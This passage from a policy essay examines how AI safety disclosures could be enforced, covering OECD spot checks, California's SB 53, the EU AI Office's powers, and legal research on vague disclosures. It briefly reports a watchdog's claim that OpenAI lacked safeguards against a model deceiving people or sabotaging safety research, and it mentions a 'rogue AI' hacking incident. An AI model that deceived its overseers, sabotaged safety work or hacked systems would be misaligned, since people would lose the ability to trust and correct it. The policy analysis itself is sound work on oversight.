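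The OECD could also use its existing power to ask for evidence. Suppose a company gave false answers to six of the 31 main questions. If OECD staff asked for proof of five answers chosen at random, they would have a 69% chance of picking at least one false answer. Companies wouldn't know in advance which five, so they would have to answer all 31 carefully. These checks would take staff time and expertise that the OECD may not have, and they would work only for answers specific enough to prove.

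### The legal checks

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). To answer opponents, legislators removed that requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

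The law still bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also mustn't mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and the state can penalise them for breaking those frameworks. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller developers too, but the penalty clause names only large ones. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

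The Attorney General can also learn about false statements from a company's own employees. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a suspected violation to the state. Unlike outside readers of a company's report, they can know about a test result that the company left out. But legislators removed contractors from this protection, and some of the people who test the models may be contractors.

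The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't done so.

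OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy but had no definitive way to measure it, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

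Whoever was right, the dispute shows that a promise is hard to enforce when the company chooses the wording. An auditor would have had the same difficulty as the watchdog. A checkable framework would name the test, the score that triggers a safeguard, and the safeguard. Any framework could use this form, shown here with an invented test and score: *If a model scores above 60% on this test, we will not release it until an outside team has tested our monitoring system.*

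California has since taken stronger action against OpenAI, but not clearly under SB 53. In late September its Attorney General served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, in an inquiry into what his office calls the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

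A claim that a company misled the public need not rest on SB 53, because older consumer protection laws also forbid misleading the public. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's hacking incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers that a mistake. The subpoena shows that a state can demand a company's internal records without waiting for an audit, but it came after an incident had already caused damage.

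The European Union's AI Office can act earlier. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a company. If these aren't enough, or if it is investigating the most serious risks, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can fine a company that refuses or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

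The EU's maximum fines are also much larger. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million (3% of revenue), compared with $1 million per violation in California. The company would need 600 violations in California, each fined at the maximum, to owe as much.

The AI Office doesn't seem to have announced a fine yet, though it may have demanded documents without telling the public. The dozens of models that appear to lack a training summary would make a simple first case, because confirming that a required document is missing doesn't require access to a company's files.

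### Does liability make answers vaguer?

Lawyers have a reason to prefer vague answers, which are harder to disprove. If Northgate reports that it closed 11 faults when one of them is still open, it has made a false statement. If it reports that it "works continuously to address identified issues", nobody can prove it wrong. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. One of them, Delphia, had claimed that it used its clients' data in its predictions, a claim specific enough for the regulator to disprove.

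American companies' annual reports offer a good test, because they must include a section on risks and investors can sue over them. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu found that courts and the SEC were less likely to criticise a risk section if it was long and full of boilerplate. A company that copies standard warnings is therefore probably acting sensibly, which supports the lawyers' view.

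Before 2005, American companies could choose whether to describe their risks, and a good warning helped to protect them from lawsuits if a forecast proved wrong. *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), by Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard, found that companies with a higher risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readable text. After the SEC made risk descriptions compulsory, the other companies improved and the gap narrowed.

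The difference seems to arise because, under the earlier rules, a warning protected a company only if it was meaningful, so companies that expected lawsuits had a reason to tailor their warnings. But companies facing more lawsuits may also have had more risks to describe, and the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

Changes in the law give cleaner evidence, but the results conflict. *Corporate Governance and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies disclosed more, including more earnings forecasts, after 23 American states, at different times, made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei, 2019) studied three other legal events that changed the risk of lawsuits from investors, and found that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk fell and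 more when it rose.

One possible explanation is that the lawsuits were about different things. An investor who claims that a company hid bad news has a weaker case if the company announced it early, so the threat of that lawsuit encourages disclosure. A lawsuit over directors' conduct may instead use the company's own statements as evidence, which gives the company a reason to say less. Both studies counted forecasts, and neither shows how an AI company would describe a failed safety test.

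For AI, this evidence suggests that the lawyers' worry is justified when a law punishes only false statements. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under a central part of the main federal fraud rule, though they can sue over half-truths. A company under a similar rule is safest if it says nothing, and next safest if it says something vague.

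If a template has a compulsory field for the number of faults still open on release day, Northgate can't avoid liability by leaving it blank or writing a slogan, because either would break the reporting rule. The good-faith exception in SB 53 also reduces the risk of giving an honest figure that later proves wrong. Northgate could report 11 closed faults, keep records of how it checked them, and correct the number if one reopened.

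California's law includes the exception but not the required field. Because a developer can meet most of the law's requirements with general summaries, it has little legal reason to risk being more exact. If the law required a short list of facts, honest companies could report them safely and the Attorney General could check them.
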